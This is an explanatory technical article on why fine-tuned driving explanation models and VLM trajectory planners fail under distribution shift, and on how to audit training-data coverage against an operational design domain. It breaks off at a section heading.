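# Why fine-tuned driving explanation models fail in unfamiliar traffic, and how to test them before deployment

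## Driving explanation models and how they are trained

A driving explanation model takes video from a car's camera and produces a short text explanation of what the car is doing and why. Researchers began building these models because passengers have no way to see what prompted a manoeuvre when a neural network turns camera images directly into steering and speed. Most are trained to reproduce explanations that people or other models have written for recorded drives.

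*DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of the output. A car approaches a traffic light at 2.15 metres per second, and the model receives about two seconds of video. When asked what the car is doing, the model outputs that it slows down to a stop, and when asked why, it outputs "since the light ahead became red". It also predicts a speed of 2.09 metres per second and a turning angle of zero degrees at the next time step.

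Any of these outputs can be wrong while the others are right. A model can often describe the car's action from the motion in the picture alone. Justifying the action is harder because the model has to pick out the reason for it from everything in view. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), human judges accepted 93.5% of the best model's descriptions and 66.0% of its justifications on 250 stretches of video. A car can also brake correctly when the explanation is false, and a true explanation doesn't guarantee that it will steer well.

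### Three ways to connect the words to the driving

The simplest design uses separate models to drive the car and explain the driving. Kim and colleagues trained one network, the controller, to predict acceleration and change of course from camera images. They then froze it and trained another network, the describer, to write about the controller's behaviour. A describer may produce a plausible reason that has nothing to do with the controller. Kim and colleagues called such text a rationalisation, as opposed to an introspective explanation, which draws on the controller's internal state. To get introspective explanations, they gave the describer the controller's predictions and encouraged it to attend to the same regions of the image as the controller. In one clip, the controller attended to a vehicle in front, and the describers trained this way wrote that the car in front was moving slowly.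 A describer trained without this link to the controller missed that vehicle and attributed the manoeuvre to a right turn.

*DriveBLIP2* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2025) does not include a controller. Its model receives two-second clips of risky moments on Tokyo streets and learns to name the important object, what it is doing and where it is. Such text may well be useful to a driver, but it describes the scene and cannot explain why a particular driving system braked.

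A joint model produces the explanation and the control values together. *ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses one video encoder, a network that condenses frames into numerical features, and feeds those features to two branches. One branch generates two short sentences, one for the action and one for the reason, and the other predicts control values such as speed and course. Training minimizes the sum of both branches' errors, so the encoder learns features useful to both. But neither branch receives the other's output, and each can run alone, so the design does not prevent the sentences from contradicting the control values.

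ADAPT's encoder was pretrained on general video, but its text branch started from random weights and learned by filling in masked words, so ADAPT is not quite a fine-tuned language model in the usual sense. It remains a reference point, and *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) names it as the study's direct motivation.

DriveGPT4 uses one pretrained language model, LLaMA 2, both to explain the driving and to predict speed and turning angle. An image encoder turns each of eight frames into 257 feature vectors, one for the whole frame and 256 for small patches of it. The system keeps the whole-frame vectors in sequence to preserve the order of events, and pools the patch vectors across frames to save memory. A small network called a projector then converts both sets of vectors into input for the language model. The model generates speed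 and turning angle as digits in the answer text, the same way it generates words.

Many current systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs) that generate the text before the motion. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text, and a VLA also outputs a driving trajectory or control commands. The VLA in *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) takes camera images and the car's recent motion, then generates a reasoning trace that states what is in the scene and what the car should do, and finally a trajectory for about the next six seconds. Each part of this sequence depends on everything before it. *GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single model, which generates its reasoning and then, immediately, a compact action code that a fixed procedure turns into a path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) attributes each change of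 architecture in the field, including the move to explicit reasoning, to the pressure for better generalisation.

Even when a model generates its text before its trajectory, the text may not affect the trajectory. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration into the same scene, and the trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had its images or its motion history. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that a stated direction does not reliably predict the path. Reasoning-action coherence, the agreement between the action described in a model's text and the action the model carries out, therefore needs its own test.

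### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

DriveGPT4, DriveBLIP2 and Alpamayo-R1 all learn to produce explanations through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a pretrained model to reproduce target outputs for given inputs. *RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to follow. Its system also retrieves similar past drives to guide each answer, but the training objective is the same.

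Preprocessing reduces the clip to eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels. A pretrained video encoder, whose weights stay fixed, converts the frames into 2,048 vectors. The projector maps each vector into the numerical format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The mapped vectors form the start of the sequence that the language model continues. Recorded speeds and other motion readings follow as digits, and then a question such as why the car is doing this.

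After the question comes the answer from the dataset, for instance "Because traffic has stopped in front". At each position the language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Training looks up the probability of the token that the annotator actually used, records a penalty, and moves to the next position with the annotator's token in place, whatever the model itself would have written. Summed over the answer, the penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

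L(θ) = − Σₜ log P_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, z)

Here z is everything that precedes the answer (video, motion readings, question), wₜ is the annotator's t-th token, and θ is the set of weights that training may change. The loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of the human answer, given z and the human tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 1% adds about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to reduce this total, clip after clip.

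The same loss can also train a model to predict a trajectory. In Alpamayo-R1, the target sequence contains the reasoning trace followed by 128 tokens that encode acceleration and curvature along the recorded path, so the model learns to reproduce the text and the trajectory together.

This is why SFT counts as imitation learning, which means learning to act or explain by copying recorded demonstrations. The formula contains the annotator's words and the model's probabilities, but no term for whether the stated reason is true. Suppose a car stops behind a lorry at a red light and the annotator writes that the light is red. The loss penalises a model that favours "because the lorry has stopped", although that reason may be just as good or better. If the annotator was mistaken, the loss rewards the model for repeating the mistake. *Alpamayo-R1* describes its SFT stage as learning reasoning traces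 through imitation, and follows it with reinforcement learning to address some of what imitation leaves out.

Language models can write some of the demonstrations used for training. ChatGPT wrote about 40,000 of the 56,000 driving examples behind DriveGPT4 without ever receiving the video. Xu and colleagues gave it the human captions, the recorded control signals and the positions of objects found by a detection program, and prompted it to write conversations about the drive. They considered 56,000 examples too few and added 223,000 general examples about images and video, because they expected a model trained only on the driving data to report vehicles and traffic lights that were not there. NVIDIA used 700,000 video segments with reasoning traces, some from human annotators and others from models such as GPT-5.

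### BDD-X, the standard dataset

DriveGPT4's other 16,000 or so training examples came from the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X), which Kim and colleagues released with a 2018 paper. ADAPT and RAG-Driver were also trained on it, and *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations, still describes it as a benchmark. It holds 77 hours of American driving in 6,984 videos of about 40 seconds each, filmed by dashboard cameras in human-driven cars. Each video typically contains three or four actions, for a total of over 26,000, and each action has a start time, an end time, a description and a justification. In one example, a car moves into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

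Kim and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the sentences in BDD-X. They chose people who knew US driving rules and asked them to imagine themselves as driving instructors. The workers watched a video of someone else's driving, marked the actions worth explaining, and typed what the driver did and why into two separate boxes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the results are rationalisations after the fact, but argue that visible evidence is often enough to determine the reason, as when a sign explains a right turn. That seems fair for ordinary driving, but a model with a perfect score on BDD-X would still only agree with onlookers, who had no access to the driver's thoughts, let alone to the inner workings of an automated controller.

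The workers annotating the video also had an advantage over the driver because they could wind it forwards as well as back. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises driving datasets in general because an annotator who sees the whole clip may cite a cause that had not yet appeared when the car acted. NVIDIA required its own annotators to choose causes from the two seconds before the decision. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) instead uses the driver's own account, recorded as live spoken commentary during 9.5 hours of driving in London. The explanations built from that material use a vocabulary of only 34 words, compared with 1,668 in the BDD-X justifications alone.

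Published sizes for BDD-X vary with how each team divides the dataset. Jin and colleagues count around 29,000 annotated behaviours. Yuan and colleagues report 16,803 question-and-answer pairs for training and 2,123 for testing, and Xu and colleagues report the same numbers of clips. *X-Blocks* uses a version that merges the description and the justification into one text, which makes it harder to examine the reasons separately. Two scores on BDD-X may therefore cover different selections of the data or different parts of the text.

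### Familiar and unfamiliar traffic

Test clips from BDD-X come from the same pool of American dashcam video as the training clips, so they are in-distribution, meaning that they cover the same range of situations. A situation outside that range is out-of-distribution, and a difference between the situations in training and those in use is a distribution shift. Yuan and colleagues deliberately created one by training on BDD-X and testing on 58 question-and-answer pairs from London, where traffic keeps to the left and the streets look different. The generalisation gap is the drop in performance from familiar scenarios to matched unfamiliar ones.

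Some situations are missing from the data because they are rare. A mattress on the carriageway, a police officer waving cars through a red light and a flooded underpass are each unlikely on any given trip, but there are so many kinds of rare event that a fleet will keep meeting them. Together they make up the long tail. Even the data on ordinary driving is heavily imbalanced. Xu and colleagues sorted their test clips by difficulty and found 1,202 easy ones, such as a stopped car or a car driving straight ahead, and 312 hard ones, such as turns and changes of traffic light. Commuters meet even these hard cases every day, so the long tail consists of much rarer situations.

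To reason about rare situations, testers need to group them into scenario classes. The traffic situations in a class share the feature that matters for the decision. A street closed by a fallen tree and a street closed by a parade both belong to the class of fully blocked roads, although they look very different. NVIDIA selected its clips using such classes, for example a vehicle cutting in or construction objects that the car has to pass. Coverage is the share of the situations expected in use that the training or test data represents.

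The conditions a system should be expected to meet in use depend on its operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, weather, speeds and traffic conditions in which its makers intend it to work. A shuttle bus might have an ODD of dry city streets in daylight at up to 40 kilometres per hour. Snow at night is outside this ODD, so the bus should not be running then. A burst water main on one of its streets on a dry afternoon may be inside the ODD but absent from the training data. This kind of mismatch is the troublesome one because the system will be driving when it happens.

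Driving models can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop testing compares a model's outputs with a recording of a human driver. If the driver slowed to 5 metres per second for a cyclist and the model predicts 9, the error is 4 metres per second, but the next frame still shows the human's drive. Xu and colleagues tested DriveGPT4's control values this way. In closed-loop testing, the model's outputs change what happens next, so a car that fails to slow ends up closer to the cyclist and the model must respond to that new situation. NVIDIA ran Alpamayo-R1 through 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in a simulator that redraws the camera view when the car leaves the recorded path. The other road users kept to their recorded movements, so a cyclist would not swerve to avoid the car. In either kind of test, a separate describer's text has no effect on the car, and a good closed-loop driving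 score is no evidence that its explanations are true.

In the earlier example of the fully blocked road, the training data might contain thousands of cars that stop for red lights and queues, but none that stops because the street ahead is impassable. By minimizing the loss, the model has learned to predict the words people write when cars stop and, if it is a VLA, the paths they drive. What explanation and trajectory will it produce for a scene unlike any in its data?

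## Why imitation fails in traffic the training data lacks

The training loss is a sum over recorded clips, so if no clip shows a street blocked by a fallen tree, the loss doesn't measure how a model responds to one. Two models that assign the same probabilities on every clip have the same loss, even if, when shown a fallen tree, one outputs "because a tree is blocking the road" and the other "because the light is red".

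Each model's next-token probabilities add up to one in any scene, so it still outputs text when the scene is unfamiliar. Because it was trained on thousands of short, confident reasons, its most likely output is another short, confident reason. The content of that reason comes from what the model learned in pretraining and what annotators usually wrote about clips with similar features.

Models rely on learned patterns for both trajectories and explanations, but the patterns from pretraining are much more useful for explanations. Web text and pictures include plenty of fallen trees but almost no paths measured in metres from a moving car. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pretrained VLM given a suitable prompt and no driving data scored 67.0 on LingoQA, a benchmark of free-form questions about driving scenes. Fine-tuning on driving questions raised this only to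 67.2. For trajectories, the paper lists OpenEMMA, which also uses a VLM without driving training. Its average error over a three-second path was 2.81 metres on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, while most trained planners in the same comparison had errors between 0.3 and 0.4 metres. So general knowledge might well be enough for a model to explain an unfamiliar scene, but probably not to plan a path through it.

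Training replaces a model's old behaviour with new behaviour that can be badly wrong outside the training data. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that was trained on nuScenes, where the y axis points forward, and then given a Miami scene from a dataset where the x axis points forward. The planner's path went 15 metres sideways, while the human driver had gone 27 metres ahead.

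### Shortcuts

Even when the training data includes a situation, the model may not learn the right reason for the answer. It may instead rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't cause it. Training often does little to correct this, because a model that relies on a shortcut can still have a low loss.

Suppose 90% of the stops in a dataset are for red lights. One model looks at the scene and always gives the correct reason a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. Another ignores the scene and gives "red light" 90% and "something else" 10% at every stop. Its average loss per stop, in nats (the unit that natural logarithms produce), is

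0.9 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

That is all the model can gain by using the scene. If red lights account for 99% of stops, and a model that ignores the scene gives them a probability of 99%, the gain falls to 0.056 nats. At 99.9% it is 0.008. When other causes make up a small share p of the stops, the gain is roughly p × (1 + ln(1/p)). As that share falls from 10% to 1%, each miss adds more loss, 4.6 nats instead of 2.3, but there are ten times fewer misses. When the share is zero, as with the fallen tree, the model gains nothing by using the scene.

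A model can reduce its loss more in other ways. Suppose it first assigns equal probability to eight phrasings of "the light is red", then learns that the annotators use only two of them, equally often. This lowers the loss by ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per red-light stop without teaching the model anything about the road.

The example is exaggerated in one respect, because a pretrained VLM can already recognise traffic lights and many obstacles, and it needs the colour of the light for other captions. The calculation shows how little pressure training can put on a model to check the cause, but tests are needed to find out whether a particular model has stopped checking.

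Shortcuts affect trajectories too, though the damage can take longer to appear. A car may stop at the fallen tree because it has learned to stop behind other stopped cars. Stopping is correct, but the car may then wait for a queue that will not move.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how extra information can lead an imitator to learn a harmful shortcut. For example, a camera might film both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The indicator predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so an imitator can learn to brake when it is on. But when the imitator drives, the indicator stays off until the car brakes, so the car may never brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered, the imitator would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian. A test on held-out recordings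 would not reveal the problem, because the indicator predicts braking there too.

For explanation models, the car's own motion can serve as the indicator. RAG-Driver, for example, receives recorded speeds as digits. From these alone, it can infer that the car has stopped, and the most common reason for stopping is then an easy guess. Annotations written with hindsight add to the problem because they can name a cause that is not yet in view, which a model can only learn to predict from whatever usually precedes it.

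Cui and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shortcut in trajectory planning. They fine-tuned three small VLMs as planners in the common way, using one camera frame and text that gave the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. When they replaced every camera image with plain grey, the error of all three planners changed by less than 1% on two datasets. The text predicted the recorded path well enough that the planners had stopped using the camera images.

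Cui and colleagues removed the numbers from the prompt and supplied three frames half a second apart, from which a model can estimate speed and acceleration. After retraining, grey images raised the error on nuScenes by 287% to 442%, depending on the model. For the model with the 442% rise, another experiment in the same paper reports a rise of only 18%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the retrained models did need their images. They did not test explanations, but the grey-image test would be easy to apply to them. If a model still outputs "because the light is red" for a grey image, it did not get that reason from the scene.

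### Errors that build up while driving

Recorded drives rarely show a car drifting towards the kerb, because human drivers correct their steering long before that. A policy (a model that chooses the car's actions) makes small errors, and each one changes its next input. After a few errors, the car may be in a position that no recording contains, where the policy is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let a policy choose a wrong action with probability e at each step, measured in the situations that the expert visits, and let each bad step cost at most 1. If errors had no aftermath, the expected cost over T steps would be about eT. In the worst case the policy never recovers from its first error, and every later step is bad as well. An error at the first step then costs T, an error at the second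 costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected total is about

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. Take an error rate of one in a thousand and ten steps per second. Over ten seconds, isolated errors would cost 0.1, and the worst case is about 5. Over twenty seconds isolated errors cost 0.2, and the worst case is about 20. Real driving is usually kinder than this, since a policy that can steer back to the centre of the lane ends the damage early. But it has to learn how to steer back, and expert recordings contain few examples.

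*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that this accounts for real failures. The researchers took policies trained to imitate recorded traffic and trained them further, letting each policy's own actions determine the next situation. At each step they took the policy's most likely actions, carried out the one that stayed closest to the recording, and taught the policy to return to the recorded path from wherever it ended up. In a planning task for a single car, this reduced collisions by 25.7% and driving off the road by 33.9%. The method used no new recordings, so a fair share of the collisions must have come from situations that the policy's own actions had created. Earlier teams had added random disturbances to the recorded paths and gained little, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the fact that the disturbances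 did not match the errors a policy actually makes.

A separate describer's errors don't grow this way, because its sentences don't affect the next frame. If it gives a false reason for one clip in a hundred, that rate should stay about the same throughout a long drive, as long as the clips resemble its training data. But the driving policy can put the car in situations unlike that data. BDD-X contains only human driving, so the view from a car stopped at an angle with two wheels on the pavement is about as unfamiliar to the describer as it is to the policy. A passenger would want an explanation in just such a situation.

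Errors can also compound within a single explanation, because in use the model continues from its own words instead of the annotator's. Once it has produced "because the light", the words "is red" are likely to follow whatever the picture shows. The next explanation starts afresh, so the damage is limited to a sentence or two. In a VLA, a bad opening could also affect the trajectory, but the experiments in *CausalDriveBench* suggest that it often doesn't, since inserted reasoning hardly changed the path.

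### What fine-tuning does to earlier knowledge

A model is most likely to explain the fallen tree sensibly if it can draw on general knowledge from pretraining, but fine-tuning can damage that knowledge. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training all the weights of pretrained image models with training only a new output layer on top of unchanged features. Averaged over ten datasets, training all the weights gave about 2 percentage points more accuracy on familiar images and about 7 points less on unfamiliar ones.

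Their explanation uses a model simple enough to calculate with, f(x) = vᵀBx. The matrix B turns the input x into features and comes from pretraining, and v is the new output layer, which starts from random values. For a training example with the correct answer y, gradient descent on the squared error changes B by an amount proportional to

(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ

Because of the factor xᵀ, B changes only along directions spanned by the training inputs and keeps its pretrained values in all others. Meanwhile, v adapts to the changed features. An unfamiliar input that lies partly outside the training directions produces a mixture of changed and unchanged features, which v does not fit. Starting v from random values makes this worse, because the errors are large at first and B changes a lot before v settles.

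Most explanation models keep the language model's pretrained output layer, so the random start matters mainly for parts added later, such as a projector or a trajectory decoder. Kumar and colleagues proved their result only for the simple model above. Experiments are needed to determine whether driving data does comparable harm to a large VLM, and the results of two studies from 2026 seem to differ.

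Huang and colleagues kept the VLM, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, frozen in their driving system. To check that choice, they fine-tuned a copy on driving questions and tested it on general ones. By contrast, *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a driving model of the same size that kept nearly all of its general ability. The table gives some of the scores.

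| Study | Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ScienceQA | school science questions | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| | FigureQA | questions about charts | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| | TallyQA | counting objects | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| | InfographicVQA | reading infographics | 89.3 | 50.2 |
| | VizWiz | photos taken by blind people | 75.6 | 50.2 |
| *Qwen-Drive-1.0* | MMMU | university-level questions | 73.4 | 72.7 |
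| | RealWorldQA | everyday scenes | 76.3 | 79.0 |
| | CountQA | counting objects | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| | Average of ten benchmarks | general knowledge, reasoning and recognition | 67.4 | 66.4 |

The scores only partly support Huang and colleagues' interpretation of their result as a loss of high-level reasoning. The score on ScienceQA, which requires reasoning, barely changed, while the heavy losses came in counting, reading and interpreting poor photographs, which depend at least as much on looking closely. Some of the fall in counting could also reflect a changed style of answer, since the scoring for TallyQA compares answer tokens and the fine-tuned model had just learned to talk about driving. That explanation is less plausible for InfographicVQA and VizWiz, where another language model judged the answers. The model still lost something useful, because an explanation model that counts badly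 and misreads signs does worse in unfamiliar traffic.

The two studies differ most clearly in their data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only on driving questions. Their paper describes the training set inconsistently, pairing LingoQA with a set of counterfactual driving questions in one place and with a different driving dataset in another, but neither version includes general material. The Qwen team trained on 1.54 million examples, of which 26% were general-purpose, or 31% counting repetitions. The team also drew on 24 public driving datasets and rewrote their questions and answers in a common style. It then used a language model to discard rewritten answers that no longer agreed with the original annotations, which removed 44% of the examples.

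The training procedure also differed. The Qwen team added a new module for detecting objects in three dimensions and trained it alone, with the VLM frozen, before training both together. This protected the VLM from the large early errors of a randomly initialised module, the problem Kumar and colleagues identified. When the team later trained the planner, it froze the VLM again, so errors in predicted paths did not alter what the VLM had learned about words and pictures.

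Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, is a third case that supports the worry about forgetting. In the Qwen team's tests, it averaged 14.7 on the ten general benchmarks. NVIDIA built it on Cosmos-Reason2, a family of models already specialised in physical reasoning, which scored between 46.9 and 60.9. But several driving models in these tests failed to produce answers in the required format, so their low scores may partly reflect a lost ability to follow instructions rather than a lost ability to recognise objects such as a fallen tree.

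Fine-tuning on driving data can badly weaken a model's general abilities, but the Qwen result shows that this is avoidable. The most plausible reason is that the training mix included general data, though the comparison cannot establish this because the two teams started from different versions of Qwen and used different general benchmarks. Counting got worse in both studies, so the protection was incomplete.

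General benchmarks also test only indirectly whether a model can explain unfamiliar traffic. The closest test in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* is a private benchmark of driving decisions in Chinese cities, where fine-tuning raised the score from 59 to 71. The Qwen team notes that the training data contained no comparable decision questions. It did contain 30,000 perception examples from Chinese roads, so the streets were not wholly new to the model. The benchmark also scores only decisions, so a model could do well with poor justifications.

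### From Boston to Singapore

Cui and colleagues tried to find out where in a planner these failures arise. They trained three VLMs of 1.6 to 3 billion parameters as planners on drives in Boston and tested them in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Each planner received three front-camera frames and predicted six positions of the car over the next three seconds. The error is the average distance in metres between the predicted positions and those of the human driver.

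According to the paper's introduction, the error of a Boston-trained model rises from 0.15 metres in Boston to 1.13 metres in Singapore, an increase of 653%. The relative increase is much smaller in the paper's main results, though still serious. The three planners have errors of about 2 metres in Boston and 4.5 to 5 metres in Singapore, which is 2.3 to 2.4 times as much.

Other work on the same pair of cities also points to error roughly doubling. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive, a planner without a language model, had an error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore after training on Boston data alone. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. *RoCA* (2025) reports an error of 0.544 metres for SparseDrive on the same transfer. The absolute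 figures depend heavily on the set-up, so it is safer to compare errors only within a study.

The tests are open-loop, so compounding does not contribute to these displacement errors. In closed-loop driving, both problems occur at once. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), researchers cloned a policy from Boston recordings and let it practise by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive all the vehicles in a simulation and learn from the outcome. Self-play exposes a policy to the consequences of its own errors. Practice in Boston helped the policy somewhat when it drove in Singapore, but the improvement levelled off far below what practice on Singapore's map achieved. This suggests that a policy can learn to cope with its own mistakes in one city and still lack what it needs to drive well in another.

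#### Activation patching

Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the city from a planner's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. It was over 95% accurate at every layer of every model. This does not help locate the fault in the planner, because a layer may carry information about the city that has no effect on the path.

They therefore used activation patching, which involves changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. The procedure starts with two scenes, one from each city, that match in the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed.

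1. Run the planner on both scenes and store the activations from every layer.
2. Run it on the Singapore scene again. At one chosen layer, overwrite the activations of the image tokens with those from the Boston scene, and leave the text tokens alone.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and measure how many metres the predicted path has moved.
4. Repeat this for every layer, then do the same for the text tokens, and average over 100 pairs of scenes.

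A large movement means that the planner's path depends on what that kind of token carries at that layer. In LFM2-VL and Qwen2-VL, tokens can draw only on earlier tokens. Image tokens mattered in the first two of LFM2-VL's 16 layers and text tokens in the next eight. In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, image tokens mattered in the first four and text tokens in the next seven. In the remaining layers of both models, neither kind of token had much effect on the path. In PaliGemma2, where image tokens can also draw on later image tokens, image tokens dominated in 25 of the 26 layers. The division into layers was almost the same for drives in Pittsburgh and Miami, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the city.

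Cui and colleagues had stripped the prompt down to the task instruction. If that instruction is the same in both cities, any difference that the text tokens carry in the middle layers must have come from the images. The text tokens may collect information from the images early on, and the later layers may then use that copy. This reading is simpler than supposing that these planners have one problem with images and another with language.

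The scores also measure movement of the path rather than error. Two scenes can match on speed and following distance while only one has a bend in the road, and patching one into the other would move the path even if both came from Boston. Pairs from a single city would provide the baseline needed to separate the effect of Singapore from that of a different street.

The individual scores are also less precise than the paper claims. It reports a 95% margin of about 0.6 metres for each, based on a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities. With 100 pairs and a maximum movement of 20 metres, that inequality gives about 2.7 metres, which is more than the whole range of the scores. The repeat measurements are more reassuring. The layers' categories hardly changed when Cui and colleagues used 500 pairs, and for LFM2-VL they were identical with a separate set of Singapore images. Reversing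 the cities also left LFM2-VL's categories unchanged, but 8 of Qwen2-VL's 28 layers changed category.

#### The repair and its results

To repair the model, Cui and colleagues trained small additions to its weights and froze the rest of it. In the layers where image tokens dominate, they trained the additions to make Boston and Singapore images produce statistically similar features. In the layers where text tokens dominate, they trained similar additions on the recorded Boston paths. The method needs images from Singapore but no recorded paths from there.

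| Model | Boston error, before | Singapore error, before | Boston error, after | Singapore error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 1.96 m | 4.51 m | 1.10 m | 4.25 m |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.17 m | 5.02 m | 1.73 m | 4.63 m |
| PaliGemma2 | 1.82 m | 4.45 m | 1.85 m | 4.19 m |

The Singapore error fell by 6% to 8%, and the repaired planners still miss by more than 4 metres. For LFM2-VL and Qwen2-VL, the gap between the cities widened because the repair helped more in Boston, where the error was already smaller. Another set of results in the paper gives different gaps for the repaired models. Those figures would mean the gap narrowed for all three, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets. The repair also has only a slight advantage over simpler methods. For LFM2-VL, the best alternative, which trains additions in a hand-picked band of layers, was 1.5 centimetres worse in Singapore.

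One of the failed alternatives shows that the generalisation gap can be small even when planners perform badly in both cities. Cui and colleagues made the features of the two cities similar in every layer and did no further training on paths. The gap shrank to about 1.5 metres, the smallest of any method, because the planners had become almost as bad in Boston as in Singapore, where the error had doubled to about 10 metres.

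The repair gave no reliable benefit in the reverse direction, from Singapore to Boston. A full rerun with LFM2-VL gave a Boston error of 4.10 metres without the repair and 4.28 with it. Cui and colleagues also tested their nuScenes planners on 100 rare or difficult scenes from Germany, including snow, heavy rain and construction zones. The average error was 14.95 metres without the repair and 13.85 with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on Boston data, without any Singapore images, gave 13.58. They conclude that the test does not establish robustness for any of the methods.

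These results all come from small planners that predict paths in open-loop tests and don't produce explanations. An explanation model trained in Boston might still correctly name a slow bus in Singapore while its path misses by 4 metres, or it might predict a decent path but give a reason that only makes sense in Boston. The patching procedure could be adapted to test explanations by measuring the change in the probability of "because the light is red" instead of the change in the path.

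## Measuring what the training data covers

Many of the failures described so far begin with a gap in the training data, such as having no clips of fallen trees or left-hand traffic. Developers can look for these gaps before running the model. They list the conditions in the ODD, tag each training clip with the conditions it shows, count the tags, and estimate how much of real traffic is still missing. The explanations need a separate audit, because a clip can show a situation that is missing from its explanation.

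### Listing the conditions

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a taxonomy for this purpose, which sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes the road's type, geometry and surface, its lanes and signs, junctions, and temporary structures. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

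*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) writes such conditions as combinations of values, one for each attribute. An audit needs this formal version because a computer can count the combinations. The boundaries between values should be objective, such as millimetres of rain per hour instead of "bad weather". A short list for an imaginary city taxi might look like this.

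| Group | Attribute | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | residential street, main road, one-way street, bus lane |
| | Junction | none, crossroads, T-junction, roundabout |
| | Signals and signs | none, traffic light, stop sign, give-way sign |
| | Surface | dry, wet, flooded, broken |
| | Passage ahead | open, narrowed, one lane closed, fully blocked |
| Environment | Rain | none, light, moderate, heavy |
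| | Light | day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| | Air | clear, mist, smoke, dust |
| Road users | Nearest road user | car, lorry or bus, cyclist, pedestrian |
| | That road user's behaviour | waiting, moving ahead, crossing, cutting in |

The last row goes beyond the ODD, because ISO treats the behaviour of other road users as part of a scenario, which combines some of the ODD's conditions with events. But explanations depend on that behaviour, since "a cyclist is crossing" is a reason to brake and "there is a cyclist" usually isn't.

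Scenario catalogues can supply further entries. *X-Blocks* lists 32 driving contexts, drawn from earlier catalogues and revised after an expert reviewed dashcam recordings. One context, rerouting around a complete closure or a blocked passage, is close to the class of fully blocked roads.

ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will run. It expects that no practical ODD will list everything that occurs there. Developers therefore also need recordings from the place of use to compare with both the ODD and the training data.

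### Tagging the clips

BDD-X has no scenario labels, so someone has to add them. A VLM is the obvious tool for labeling tens of thousands of clips, but current evidence suggests that it will miss a good deal. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) tested four VLMs on 232 concepts, most of them fine-grained, based on an extended part of the ISO taxonomy. With ten images per concept, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the main concept in 73% of images, GPT-4o in 72%, Llama 4 Maverick in 67% and Molmo-72B in 45%. Newer models may do better.

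The prompt mattered as much as the model. With all 232 concepts in one flat list, GPT-4o found 40%. Splitting the task into five prompts, each for one kind of concept such as signs or weather, raised this to 59%, and adding step-by-step criteria raised it to 73%. But when the researchers had the model first identify the road type and then consider only concepts that fit it, the result fell to 22%. They attribute this to early mistakes, since a wrong road type can rule out the right concepts.

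The best prompt uses about 24,500 tokens per image, not counting the image itself. Tagging one frame from each of the 16,803 BDD-X training clips would therefore take about 411 million tokens.

Ünal and colleagues chose images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight, so dashcam video is probably harder to tag. They also left out moving road users, so the results do not show how well a VLM would tag the items in the last two rows of the table. They consider 73% too low for a system that monitors the ODD from inside the car, but good enough for offline work that people check, which includes auditing training data.

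### Counting values, pairs and triples

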